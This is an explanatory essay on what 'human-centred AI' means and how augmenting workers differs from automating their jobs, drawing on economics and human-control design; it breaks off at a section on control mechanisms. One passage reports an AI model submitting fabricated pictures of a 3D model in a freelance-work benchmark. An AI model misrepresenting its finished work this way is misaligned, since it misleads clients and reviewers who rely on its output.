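# What "human-centred AI" means, and how it differs from automating work

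## What people mean by "human-centred AI"

Human-centred AI (HCAI) is an approach to designing and deploying artificial intelligence so that it serves people's needs and extends their abilities while they keep control of it. The phrase caught on around 2019 among researchers in human–computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers, and companies, universities and governments have since taken it up. Article 1 of the EU's AI Act lists the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence" among the law's purposes. People who use the phrase mostly contrast it with automation, meaning machines doing work that people used to do. In workplaces, it usually comes with a promise that software will take over routine work and staff will gain time for human contact, judgement and complex cases.

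### One tool, two uses

A social worker who visits a family in the morning has to write up the visit in the afternoon. An AI scribe, which records a conversation and drafts the written note, can do most of the writing, and the social worker corrects and signs the draft. If a council employs ten social workers on 37-hour weeks and the scribe saves each of them four hours a week, the council has 40 hours of freed time a week to put to other uses. It could keep all ten in post with the same families, and each family would see more of its social worker. Or it could leave the next vacancy unfilled and share that person's cases among the other nine. They would have just enough time to do the work of ten, so families would see no more of their social workers than before.

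The numbers are made up. The software doesn't determine which of the two outcomes occurs, because the recording, the draft and the signature are the same in both. A manager decides when setting the staffing budget, perhaps a year after the purchase. Knowing what real employers do with such hours requires evidence.

A task is one piece of work, such as writing up a visit, and a job is the bundle of tasks that one person holds. Automation means that a machine does a task that a person did before. Augmentation means that a machine helps a person do a task better or faster, or do one that was previously out of reach. The scribe automates most of the drafting. Whether it augments the social worker depends on how the freed time is used and on whether writing the note helped them think about the family. An AI agent goes further than a scribe by using software tools to carry out a task of many steps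 without a person directing each one. It might read the case file, draft the note, book the next visit and fill in a referral form. If a person must approve any of this before it takes effect, that person is the human in the loop.

### The main definitions

About two in three academic papers on human-centred AI don't define the term, according to *Defining Human-Centered AI* (Schmager, Pappas and Vassilakopoulou, 2023), which reviewed 109 relevant papers from a July 2022 search of a large database of scientific literature. Among the rest, the most popular wording came from the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who wrote of amplifying, augmenting and enhancing human performance with systems that are reliable, safe and trustworthy. Shneiderman treats human control and automation as separate scales, so a system can score high on both. In the essay *Human-Centered AI*, in *Issues in Science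 and Technology*, Shneiderman says the goal is to "amplify, rather than erode, human agency".

Yvonne Rogers, a professor of interaction design at University College London, includes the contrast with automation in her definition of human-centred AI, under which AI systems should enhance human capacities and improve people's experiences "rather than replacing them through automation". A team at IBM gave a similar definition in 2022, describing it as systems that "amplify and augment rather than displace human abilities", preserve human control, and are transparent, equitable and respectful of privacy.

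The European Union's wording has a different emphasis, on the rights of the people an AI system affects. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes AI as "not an end in itself, but a tool that has to serve people", with human well-being as the final aim, and Recital 6 of the AI Act uses almost the same words. The Commission endorses seven requirements, including human agency and oversight, privacy, non-discrimination and accountability. It says briefly that AI should enhance people's abilities and not replace them, but its account of the seven requirements does not mention employment. The European Parliament's *Comprehensive European industrial policy on artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) gives work more attention. This resolution asked for human-centred AI and robotics that would help people in their jobs as well as in their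 homes.

Schmager and colleagues find two ideas, augmentation and control, in nearly all of these definitions and build their own composite definition around them. The agreement is limited, however, because the definitions differ on what AI should not replace. IBM's researchers refer to human *abilities*, whereas Rogers, Churchill and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centred AI or AI-Enabled HCI?*, restate the goal as augmenting *people* in their tasks rather than replacing them. The Commission's sentence can be read either way. The difference matters for the council with nine social workers, because all nine may have kept or even improved their abilities even though the tenth lost a post.

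The definitions are also vague about which people count. On its *Human-Centered AI* page, IBM Research offers to extend human capabilities "for the good of our products, clients, and society at large", a list that omits employees, although two of its researchers, Geyer and Dugan, did name drivers, authors and chemists as workers affected by automation in their talk *Human-Centered AI @ IBM Research*. The philosophical critique *Making sense of the human in human-centered AI* argues more generally that writers in this field appeal to "the human" without examining the word. It lists universalism and individualism among the habits of the prominent texts, and draws on the philosopher Hannah Arendt to propose that human life is political. That is true of the social-work case, where the client wants time, the social worker wants a bearable caseload and the council wants to balance a budget. Calling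 the scribe "human-centred" does not resolve the conflict between these interests.

### Supporting skill or matching it

Some definitions of human-centred AI combine two conflicting aims, making AI more like humans and not replacing them. In 2019 Wei Xu, a human factors researcher, proposed a definition with three parts: ethical design that does not replace humans, technology that becomes "more like human intelligence", and design that makes AI understandable and usable. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI likewise wants to augment people and to "draw inspiration from" them. The closer a system comes to doing what a trained person does, the easier it is for an employer to use it in that person's place.

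The cognitive scientist Olivia Guest takes this tension as a starting point. Guest (2025), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, compares the statements of Rogers, IBM and the EU with university courses and research programmes, and finds four themes woven together:

- supporting or enhancing human skills, without displacing them and without violating fundamental rights;
- building in values that people hold, explainability and transparency among them;
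- taking human behaviour as the benchmark, so that "human-level" performance counts as success;
- studying AI systems with the methods of psychology, as if they stood on the same footing as people.

In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, published in *Behavioral Sciences* in April 2026, Guest (2026) argues that the label excludes nothing. Guest defines AI as any relationship in which an artefact seems to take over some human cognitive labour, however small the part, which includes the use of an abacus or an alarm clock. All such artefacts depend on the people who use and programmed them, and chatbots also depend on badly paid workers who refined the output and whom users never see. Since every AI system already has humans at its centre, one has to ask what a given system does to them. Guest distinguishes between artefacts that enhance, replace or displace human thinking.

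Guest then replies to each theme. People who claim to support skill must notice when displacement happens and act on it. Values hold in a system only as long as people keep upholding them, because no formal property of the software guarantees them. On the last two themes, Guest would drop benchmarks altogether as a measure of anything meaningful, and does not regard a match between human and machine behaviour as evidence of how either one works.

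The first reply applies directly to workplaces, but the rejection of benchmarks applies less well. Guest argues against inferring a human-like mind from a high score, and the argument has force there. An employer, however, can replace a worker with a machine that resembles the worker only in its output. A council deciding whether to fill a vacancy needs notes that are good enough for the price, whether or not its AI scribe has a mind, and testing the notes helps it judge whether they are.

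The tension remains in later writing. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, the opening chapter of a handbook, describes AI as both a tool and a possible collaborator, provided that humans keep leadership and final authority. Xu reports that critics, including Shneiderman, think talk of AI "teammates" can lead to humans losing that authority. The second review by Schmager, Pappas and Vassilakopoulou, *Understanding Human-Centred AI* (2025), lists augmentation, AI autonomy and automation as the purposes that the field assigns to its systems. So the field recognises automation as one of its purposes, even though many people who use the term "human-centred AI" define it by contrast with automation. This is a contradiction only if automating a task and augmenting a person exclude each other, and the example of the scribe suggests that they need not.

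### Where the idea came from

The promise of the workplace version of human-centred AI is much older than the phrase. In 1957 the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider tried to log what he did in the hours he counted as work. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) reported that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding information, plotting graphs, or teaching an assistant to plot them. Converting six experimental results to the same measure once took several hours, after which he needed only a few seconds to compare them and see the answer. He admitted that one self-observed man was a poor sample, but he drew from it a division of labour in which people would set goals, frame hypotheses and judge results, while computers did the "routinizable" work in between.

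In the same paper, Licklider described existing automated systems in which the remaining operators were "there more to help than to be helped", doing whatever engineers had found infeasible to automate. He called these "humanly extended machines" and did not count them as partnerships. He also thought the partnership between people and computers would be temporary, because machines would in time outdo the human brain at most of the functions then considered uniquely human. He cited an estimate that machines alone could do much thinking of military significance by 1980, which left about 15 years of collaboration, though he allowed that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

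In Britain in the 1970s and 1980s, Howard Rosenbrock, a control engineer in Manchester, and Mike Cooley, an engineer and trade unionist from Lucas Aerospace, used the term "human-centred systems" for their project to design tools around the machinist's skill. Computer-controlled machine tools were spreading through factories, and managers commonly had office planners write the cutting programs, which left the machinist to load metal and watch. Rosenbrock and Cooley wanted tools such as a lathe that the machinist would program on the shop floor, drawing on years of experience cutting metal. They thought engineers should start from the worker's skill and find a machine that would keep it in use, whereas Licklider started from what a computer could do and gave people the rest.

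The current interest in human-centred AI dates from 2019 and 2020, when Stanford launched its institute, the Commission published its communication and Shneiderman published his first papers using the term. Xu compares this period to the personal-computer boom of the 1980s, when engineers built machines for other experts and a movement for human-centred design grew up in response. *AI, Jobs, and the Automation Trap* (2025) argues that, despite decades of work on human-centred design, most AI is still designed and deployed to replace human tasks rather than support human capabilities.

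### Two readings

On one reading, AI is human-centred if it automates routine work and frees people to do the rest. This applies Licklider's division of labour to an office or a hospital, and it appeals to people who have a lot of paperwork. An observer can check whether the automated tasks were routine, whether the tool saves time after corrections, and whether the saved time goes where the employer said it would.

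The work left for people keeps shrinking. Rogers and colleagues, preparing a debate for the main conference on human–computer interaction in April 2026, describe how generative AI has changed their own profession since late 2022. Members of that profession made the case for augmentation, but AI can now competently do much of their skilled work, including extensive desk research, simulating users, analysing themes in interviews, designing websites, coding and even writing an impressive conference paper. One company sells user research that replaces users with "human-like AI participants".

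Their colleagues disagree about how to respond. More than 400 qualitative researchers signed an open letter against using generative AI for reflexive thematic analysis, a method in which the researcher interprets interviews and examines their own part in the interpretation. The signatories argued that making meaning is a human practice. The researcher Susanne Friese replied that this was like rejecting highlighters because they cannot interpret a text, since researchers can use the tool without handing over the interpretation. Neither side relies mainly on the quality of the machine's output. Xu, by contrast, still argues that people must stay involved because AI alone cannot handle many complex or unfamiliar situations. That may be a sound reason for keeping a person on a particular task today, but it will no longer apply once the software can handle those situations. Reasons based on what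 the work is for, or who should answer for it, do not depend on the software's limits in the same way.

The second reading begins from this change. Phil Brown, a professor and AI Fellow in the UK Ministry of Justice, sets it out in *What Does a Human-Centric Approach to AI Mean*, a short statement about prisons, probation and courts. Brown argues that the familiar talk of a "human in the loop" and of freeing up time for higher-value work rests on the assumption that technology is human-centric because it automates routine tasks. But AI is increasingly able to take on professional judgement and decision-making, "the very parts of work many people value most". A rule that gives machines whatever they can do routinely then protects very little of this work. Brown wants systems that support judgement instead, and describes good public service as a combination of knowing (expertise), doing (practical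 intervention) and connecting (winning the trust of people in difficulty). Productivity should mean safer communities, less reoffending and sustainable workloads rather than hours saved. Brown also warns that badly designed AI could standardise work and strengthen central control at the expense of frontline discretion, a danger that time-saving figures would not show.

Brown's text is a statement of aims on a departmental blog and contains no results. Speed is still one of the aims, as the closing promise of "faster, better and more tailored services" shows, but Brown adds a further demand on the employer. Suppose the next version of the social worker's scribe adds a suggested risk level for the child to the end of each note. On the first reading, this may look like more of the same help, with another few minutes saved for the family. On the second, the council has moved part of a professional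 judgement into the software and must now show that the social worker can still form a different view, has the time to do so, and will not be penalised for recording it.

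## Automating a task, assisting with it and creating new work

A tool can help a worker every day and still leave that worker with lower pay or no job. MIT economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) explain why in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*. They argue that much of a wage reflects expertise, meaning know-how specific to a kind of task, and that expertise earns money only when somebody needs it and few people have it. For example, school crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but in the United States the guards typically earn around $40,000 a year and the controllers about $145,000. Almost any able-bodied adult can learn to be a crossing guard in one to three days, whereas a controller needs years of classes and thousands of hours of apprenticeship.

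The three economists call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. This is a stricter test than whether the technology raises output, and stricter than most definitions of human-centred AI. A worker can have full control of a tool and still be easy to replace.

### Five kinds of technology

Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five kinds, with examples mostly from an electrician's work. They compare how each kind affects output per hour, the value of expertise and labour's share of income, which is the part of an industry's or country's income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of machines, software and other capital.

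| Kind | Example | Output per hour | Value of expertise | Labour's share of income | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Electric cable stripper in place of a hand tool | Up | Up or down | Roughly unchanged | Depends |
| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Up | Up or down | Roughly unchanged | Depends |
| Automating | Robot that installs cable | Up | Down | Down | No |
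| Expertise-levelling | Pulse oximeter | Up | Up for newcomers, possibly down for incumbents | Up or down | Depends |
| Task-creating | Ethernet, fibre optics, occupancy sensors | Up | Up | Up | Yes |

Output rises in every row, so a productivity figure cannot tell an employer or a union which kind of technology they have.

A labour-augmenting technology makes people more effective at tasks they already do. An electrician with an electric cable stripper finishes sooner, but so do competitors with the same tool, so the price of the work may drop. If the electrician wires three rooms a day instead of two but can charge only 60 per cent of the old price per room, daily takings fall by a tenth. A capital-augmenting technology improves a machine that people already use, with much the same effects. In both cases people and machines keep the tasks they had, so labour's share hardly moves.

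Automation changes that division of tasks. Once a robot can install cable, builders don't need electricians for that job even if orders for cabling soar, and the electricians' knowledge of cabling earns them little in their next job. Prices usually fall, which benefits customers, and workers elsewhere may gain, but labour's share of the industry's income falls. In American manufacturing, that share fell from 74 to 46 per cent between 1981 and 2016. Acemoglu and colleagues associate this decline with automation.

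An expertise-levelling technology lets one group of workers do what only a more expert group could do before. Measuring the oxygen in a patient's blood used to require someone to draw the blood, a laboratory technician to analyse it and a doctor or nurse to interpret the result. With a pulse oximeter, a medical technician can read the level quickly. The medical technician becomes more useful, while the others lose the advantage of a scarce skill unless they can move on to harder cases.

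Task-creating technologies produce demand for skills that hardly anyone has yet. Computer networks and heating that responds to occupants made the wiring of buildings far more complicated, and workers had to learn to plan, install and maintain it. Acemoglu and colleagues call only this kind of technology unambiguously pro-worker, because those who learn the new work take nothing from existing experts and people end up doing a larger share of all tasks. They consider it the main reason that a century of automation did not drive labour's share towards zero. In 2018, more than six in ten American workers had an occupational specialty that did not exist in 1940.

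The paper itself gives reasons for caution about the word "unambiguously". Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery. Many of these were new occupations, but they required little expertise and paid little, so the three economists class them as closer to "more work" than to "new work". This makes the claim that new work raises the value of expertise partly true by definition. New work may also go to people other than those whose jobs were automated. After 1980, automation in the United States mainly removed production and clerical jobs, while much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial and required more education.

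### Three tools for aircraft mechanics

Most technologies combine several of the five kinds. Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate this with three hypothetical AI tools for American aircraft mechanics. The occupation had 161,000 members in 2024, median pay of $79,000 and federal certification exams.

The Aviation Maintenance Automator is a hard hat with cameras, microphones and heat sensors, and software that directs the wearer through each inspection and repair. Its makers promise that "any kid with a screwdriver" can use it, and they hope eventually to replace the wearer with a robot. An airline that needs only basic mechanical ability has no reason to pay a mechanic $79,000, so mechanics' pay would drop even if airlines hired more of them.

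Trained technicians upload diagnostic data, photographs and notes to the Assistant, which recommends tests and procedures, completes the regulatory paperwork and generates practice cases. It creates new work by helping technicians diagnose rare faults that were previously too difficult. It also levels expertise, because juniors can take on repairs that used to go to experienced mechanics. Acemoglu and colleagues consider it close to pro-worker but admit that experienced mechanics may not welcome the competition.

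Liftoff retrains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft. Demand for that work is growing and almost nobody does it yet, so the trainees don't undercut anyone. Liftoff is the only one of the tools that passes the test without reservations, though largely because its inventors assumed there were no incumbents. They concede that such cases are rare, and that today's trainees may object in a few years when Liftoff II makes the job even easier to enter.

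In the hangar, the Automator and the Assistant would be hard to tell apart, because in both cases a person repairs the aircraft by following a machine's advice. They differ in how much that person has to know. This difference may shrink over time, because as the Assistant's advice becomes more complete, the airline has less need for a technician who could do the repair without it. MIT Sloan, the business school where Johnson teaches, warns managers that a tool can support employees in a narrow sense while the value of their expertise declines.

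Even the Automator helps some workers, because it lets people become mechanics who otherwise could not. Ride-hailing apps similarly let millions of people drive for a living by removing the need to know a city's streets. The number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose sharply between 2000 and 2018, while their average earnings fell from 67 to 55 per cent of the economy-wide average. Acemoglu and colleagues do not count ride-hailing as pro-worker, although the newcomers vastly outnumber the drivers who lost out.

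### Saving labour and making expertise cheap

Hollywood screenwriters welcomed one form of automation, the word processor, which took over retyping and much of the work of correcting a script. They resisted another, generative AI, and limits on its use were among the issues in the 2023 Writers Guild strike. Acemoglu and colleagues think these reactions were consistent. Studios pay screenwriters for knowing how to construct a story as well as for the hours they spend writing. A word processor saves some of those hours but leaves the know-how as scarce as it was, whereas a machine that drafts passable scripts gives studios a cheap substitute for it.

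The same distinction applies to the social worker's AI scribe. A council employs social workers for their judgement about families, so a scribe that writes up visits mostly saves labour, unless social workers form that judgement partly by writing the notes. The version that also suggests a risk level begins to supply that judgement itself. If its suggestions are good, the council may eventually decide that someone with less training could make the visits.

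### How a helpful tool can cut jobs

Saving labour can also put jobs at risk. Suppose ten people handle 1,000 cases a year, or 100 each, and a new tool halves the time each case takes. A person still works on every case, but each employee can now handle 200, so five people are enough. The employer needs all ten only if demand doubles to 2,000 cases, if staff spend as long on each case as they did before, or if they take on other work that fills five full-time posts.

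Smaller changes can add up. The number of staff required is

10 × ½ × (growth in demand) × (growth in attention per case).

If the number of cases rises by a fifth and the employer lets staff spend a quarter more time on each case than the new minimum, the office needs 10 × ½ × 1.2 × 1.25 = 7.5 people. The employer then has to find other work for the remaining two and a half posts or cut them.

Demand sometimes grows fast enough that employment rises even as each worker produces more. Jet engines greatly increased the passenger-miles a pilot could fly in an hour, but *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) points out that the number of pilots rose because so many more people flew. Cheaper flights attract passengers, but faster case notes do not increase the number of families in difficulty. A council with a long waiting list could still use some of the hours saved to shorten it.

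This arithmetic makes some real examples of pro-worker AI harder to judge. Schneider Electric has a tool that drafts maintenance recommendations for its engineers from sensor data and help requests, and engineers reportedly complete their reports in half the time. Acemoglu and colleagues count the tool as pro-worker because they expect it to let engineers take on harder assignments, but they have no data on wages. Halving the time per report is also how the office of ten came to need only five people. It would take figures on staffing or on the harder assignments to show whether Schneider's engineers are doing more difficult work or the company needs fewer of them.

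A search tool at the US Patent and Trademark Office finds documents similar to those an examiner has marked as relevant. If examiners use it to compare inventions more deeply than they could before, their judgement may become more valuable. If they only get through applications faster, the tool may just save labour.

For the same reason, counting helpful uses of AI reveals little about employment. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026) analyses 3,364 patterns of use from the Anthropic Economic Index, a dataset on how people use Anthropic's AI models. It classifies 78.7 per cent as augmentation and 21.3 per cent as automation, and presents this as a challenge to the idea that AI is a "job killer". The percentages describe whether people go back and forth with the software or hand over a whole task. In the office of ten, all the staff might go back and forth with it, and every use would count as augmentation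 in the year that five of them lost their jobs.

### The Turing Trap

Brynjolfsson is most concerned with bargaining power. The title of his essay, "The Turing Trap", refers to Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine succeeds if people cannot distinguish its answers from a human's. Brynjolfsson argues that when machines replicate what workers can already do, employers can manage without those workers, whose wages and political influence then decline. A fully automated economy could in principle share its wealth widely, but people who weren't needed for production could not insist on a share and would depend on whoever controlled the technology. The trap is an equilibrium in which people without power have no way to improve their position. But when machines enable people to do things they couldn't do before, employers still need those people, who can demand part of the gains.

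Brynjolfsson also thinks imitation is the less productive course. If Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek myth, had built machines to do every job in ancient Greece, including herding, pottery and bloodletting, the Greeks would have had endless leisure and free pottery. But their standard of living would still have been far below today's, because most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services. Likewise, replacing a bookshop's cashiers with robots would have saved a little money, whereas Amazon changed how people find and buy books.

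Brynjolfsson uses "augmentation" to mean giving people new abilities, which is closest to what Acemoglu and colleagues call task creation. What they call "labour-augmenting" technology, such as a faster cable stripper, would not count as augmentation in his sense.

Critics object that one technology can automate some people's work and assist other people. *The Turing Transformation* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2023) gives the example of London's taxi drivers, most of whom studied for three to four years to memorise the city's streets. Digital maps imitate that skill exactly, as Brynjolfsson fears, but they have also opened the trade to almost anyone with a car. The computer and the internet gave people new abilities, but widened inequality because educated workers were best placed to use them.

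Their model shows when imitation helps workers as a group. Suppose a taxi service needs equal amounts of navigation and driving, so that its output is *Y* = min(navigation, driving). At first only skilled navigators are worth hiring. Each produces one unit in two hours and earns at most 1, while everyone else earns, say, 0.8 in other work. When software takes over navigation, anyone can drive for both hours, and each driver's output after costs is

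2(1 − β)(1 − *c*),

where β is the productivity lost by splitting up the job and *c* is the price of the software per unit of output. With β at 0.25 and *c* at 0.4, that comes to 0.9. A navigator who earned 1 loses a tenth, and the others gain an eighth. If every worker had been a skilled navigator, all of them would lose if firms adopted the software, which is the Turing Trap. The result depends on workers receiving the whole surplus, and Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether the owners of AI would have enough market power to keep it.

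Gonçalves (2025) argues in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* that the distinction between automation and augmentation is too vague to guide anyone. The operator of a nineteenth-century knitting frame could produce far more than any craftsman, but calling that operator "augmented" ignores the several workers whose livelihoods the machine destroyed. Gonçalves also doubts that the skills a machine augments today will stay useful for long. Brynjolfsson concedes in a footnote that the line between machines that complement workers and machines that substitute for them is clear in theory but "can be trickier in practice".

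### Replacement, enhancement and displacement

Guest distinguishes between replacing, enhancing and displacing human thinking by what happens to people's own abilities. In *replacement*, the tool does some mental work and the person's abilities stay as they were, which Guest considers neutral. *Enhancement* is beneficial because the person gains a skill. *Displacement* is harmful because people lose skills or never acquire them, and the technology usually hides the labour of the people it depends on.

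Guest illustrates these with tools for arithmetic. An abacus enhances its user's abilities, because it requires someone who knows how to move the beads, and learning to do so improves mental arithmetic. A pocket calculator replaces some effort for an adult who can already add. For a child who has not learned to add, it is a form of displacement, because the child can get answers without ever learning. The electronic computer displaced the human computers, many of them women, who did calculations by hand for organisations such as NASA. One of them, Katherine Johnson, could work backwards from a capsule's landing point to its launch time, and when the machines arrived, her colleagues had her check the machines' results.

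The calculator example shows that Guest classifies relationships rather than objects. The labels are not always consistent, since Guest puts an adult's calculator under replacement in one place and calls it "likely enhancement" in another. For current AI, Guest labels language models that write essays, image generators and companion chatbots all as displacement, without the distinction between users made for the calculator.

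These schemes can classify the same tool very differently. In 1931 Mary Smith woke dockers in Limehouse, London, by firing a peashooter at their windows. Guest calls the alarm clock that ended her trade a neutral replacement, because sleepers lost no mental ability. Acemoglu and colleagues would call it automation, though of a job that required little scarce expertise. Guest mostly considers the person who uses the tool, while the economists consider everyone who is paid to do the same work.

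Agrawal and colleagues describe a British landscaper who wrote poorly and whose mentor used OpenAI's software to turn his garbled message to a customer into a polite email. They welcome this because bad writing had been holding him back in his trade. In the five-part scheme it is expertise-levelling, good for him and possibly bad for people who write for a living. In his essay, Brynjolfsson warns against concentrating on machines like this, which copy an existing human skill. Guest would call it displacement, because the landscaper learns nothing about writing. These judgements can all be true, since he may win more customers, write no better than before and contribute slightly to a copywriter's loss of income.

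Acemoglu and colleagues do not always keep to their own categories. In 2024 a Chinese delivery platform added a tool that converts speech to text and back, so that couriers with impaired hearing could telephone customers. These couriers had received worse reviews than others with similar experience, and the tool closed the gap. The economists list the tool as pro-worker, but by their definitions it looks like expertise-levelling, since it enabled one group to do what others already did. Levelling does much less damage when the ability is common, though, and nearly every courier can make a phone call, so the tool did not devalue anyone's scarce expertise.

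### Does AI suit collaboration better than automation?

If AI can behave like an expert, employers might be expected simply to use it in place of experts. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that some will. In many more cases, they argue, AI will prove better at collaborating, for the following reasons:

1. A tool that automates a task has to be nearly faultless almost all the time.
2. A tool that assists an expert can be useful without being anywhere near faultless.
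3. AI is not faultless, because it improvises from examples and does not follow fixed rules.

They write that nobody would accept a spreadsheet that invented values, or a vending machine that customers could talk into giving away PlayStations. But a stethoscope does not need to be infallible, because a doctor interprets what it picks up.

The claim that AI makes mistakes is the easiest to check, and in late 2026 it still holds for whole pieces of professional work. The research organisation Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average, with credit given for partly finished work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*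 (Hong, 2026) covers six models, including the successors to those two, and reports that none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

Errors are also common on other tests, though scores vary. On Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, the best agent scores about 75 per cent on tasks from banking, law and consulting that take professionals several hours. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. The Remote Labor Index is stricter, because human reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept the finished product. Its 240 real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, took humans a median of 11.5 hours. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that Claude Fable 5 did 16.1 per cent of them acceptably in July 2026. The best system in October 2025 had managed 2.5 per cent.

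That rate of improvement means the claim may not hold for long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates the length of task an agent can complete with a 50 or 80 per cent chance of success, where length is the time a human expert needs. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks, mostly in software, could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A horizon for 99 per cent reliability would come closer to "nearly faultless", but METR doesn't report one because that would take many more tasks, and very short ones. It expects the 99 per cent horizon to follow a similar upward trend. It also notes that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs, which involve other people, background knowledge and results that no program can score.

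The claim about collaboration holds only if the expert can recognise the tool's mistakes. This is harder with AI than with a stethoscope, because bad output often looks like good output. In one project in the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 submitted fabricated pictures of a 3D model, and a reviewer could discover this only by opening the model itself. People are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that some combinations of people and AI do worse than either would alone.

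The weakest premise is that automation has to be nearly faultless. That is true in surgery, but elsewhere an employer may compare the machine with an employee who also makes mistakes and costs more, or decide that customers will tolerate errors. Machine translation is far from perfect, yet Acemoglu and colleagues themselves report that employment of professional translators in the United States has declined modestly and that forecasters expect it to fall further.

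An employer can also automate most of a job with an unreliable tool by paying someone to catch the failures. Suppose each case in the office of ten takes an hour. An AI agent attempts every case and gets 80 per cent of them right. A person spends ten minutes checking each one and redoes the failures from scratch, so the average case takes 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 22 minutes of human time, and fewer than four people can do the work of ten. If a proper check takes 40 minutes instead, the average rises to 52 minutes and the office needs nearly nine people. The number of posts left depends less on the agent's error rate than on how long a person takes to find the errors, and an employer under pressure to save money can settle for a ten-minute check even when a proper one takes longer.

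## How designers keep people in control of highly automated systems

People can control an AI agent by setting limits before it starts, interrupting it while it works, or reversing what it has done. They can also pay someone to check every finished case, but that is expensive. Engineers long assumed that any such control meant less automation.

### The single scale

The best-known version of that assumption comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, who studied how people remotely operate undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. They ranked the ways of dividing a decision between a person and a computer on ten levels, roughly as follows:

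1. The person does everything without the computer's help.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It carries out its recommendation unless the person vetoes it within a set time.
7. It acts, then informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
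10. It decides and acts alone, ignoring the person.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can have a different level of automation at each stage. The social worker's AI scribe gathers information almost unaided when it records a visit, and does some of the analysis when it drafts the note, but the social worker still chooses what to do about the family. If the scribe also suggests a risk level for the child, it takes on more of that choice.

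Shneiderman objects that even this refined version treats full automation as the goal. That seems harsh, since Parasuraman and colleagues wanted to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. But the single scale spread widely. The car industry's six levels of self-driving, for example, run from no automation to full autonomy, and the driver has less to do at each higher level.

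### Two axes

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, puts human control on one axis and automation on the other, and argues that designers should often aim for a high level of both. In a phone camera, for example, the software sets the aperture and focus, compensates for shaking hands and adjusts to difficult light. The user sees the picture before taking it, moves or zooms to change it, decides whether to use the flash, and can crop or brighten the picture afterwards. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, the user can tap the person on the screen to refocus.

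The older scale still holds for any single decision, since the user doesn't choose the focus if the camera does. Both axes can be high because a photograph involves many decisions. The camera makes the technical ones, while the user chooses the subject, framing and moment, and can take back control of the focus when the camera gets it wrong.

The two axes produce four combinations. Shneiderman gives examples of each and also describes how a device for relieving pain after surgery would work in all four:

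| Human control | Automation | Examples | Pain relief designed this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Phone camera, lift | The patient presses a trigger, software works out a safe dose, and hospital staff monitor hundreds of pumps |
| Low | High | Airbag, anti-lock brakes, pacemaker | The machine chooses doses from the time of day, the patient's activity and body sensors |
| High | Low | Riding a bicycle, playing the piano | The patient presses a trigger, and the pump enforces a wait between doses |
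| Low | Low | Clock, mousetrap, land mine | A drip bag delivers a fixed amount |

The fully automatic pump's sensors can't measure how much pain the patient feels, but the patient can signal it with the trigger. Combining high human control with high automation is not always the right goal, though. An airbag has to inflate before anyone could approve it, and people who play the piano for pleasure don't want a machine to do it for them.

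The lift shows a limit of the framework. Passengers choose a floor and watch their progress on a display, firefighters can override the system, and software coordinates the cars. This design also replaced the lift operator, as Shneiderman mentions in passing. The control axis covers only what a system's users can do, so a system can rate highly on both axes and still put someone else out of work.

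### Too much automation, too much control

Shneiderman warns of danger at the far end of each axis. The example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose software pushed the aircraft's nose down to prevent a stall. The software relied on a single sensor. Its designers believed the software could not fail, so they left it out of the manual, and pilots were not trained to override it. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. According to Angelique Taylor's *AI Designed With Humans in Mind* (2022), a review of Shneiderman's later book, the pilots in both crashes tried to pull the aircraft up while the software, misled by a faulty sensor, kept pushing it down.

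Designers who keep people in control still have to limit that control, because too much of it lets people make deadly mistakes that a machine could have prevented. Aircraft block reverse thrust until a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground, and some cars won't start until the driver passes a breath test. Patient-operated pain pumps typically block another dose for six to ten minutes after each one.

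It is hard to say how much is too much, because Shneiderman provides no measure of either axis and lists this as future research. Without measures, people can disagree about where a familiar tool belongs. Shneiderman cites spell checking as automation that preserves the user's control, whereas Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, places a word processor with a spell-checker low on both axes. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes Shneiderman's framework as "programmatic", meaning that it sets a direction without explaining how a person and a machine get there. Designers need specific mechanisms to do that.

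### Eight mechanisms

Shneiderman recommends interfaces that keep the objects of interest in view, let people act in small, reversible steps and acknowledge each action. Designers of AI agents can choose from at least eight mechanisms for keeping people in control, which apply before, during or after the system's work.

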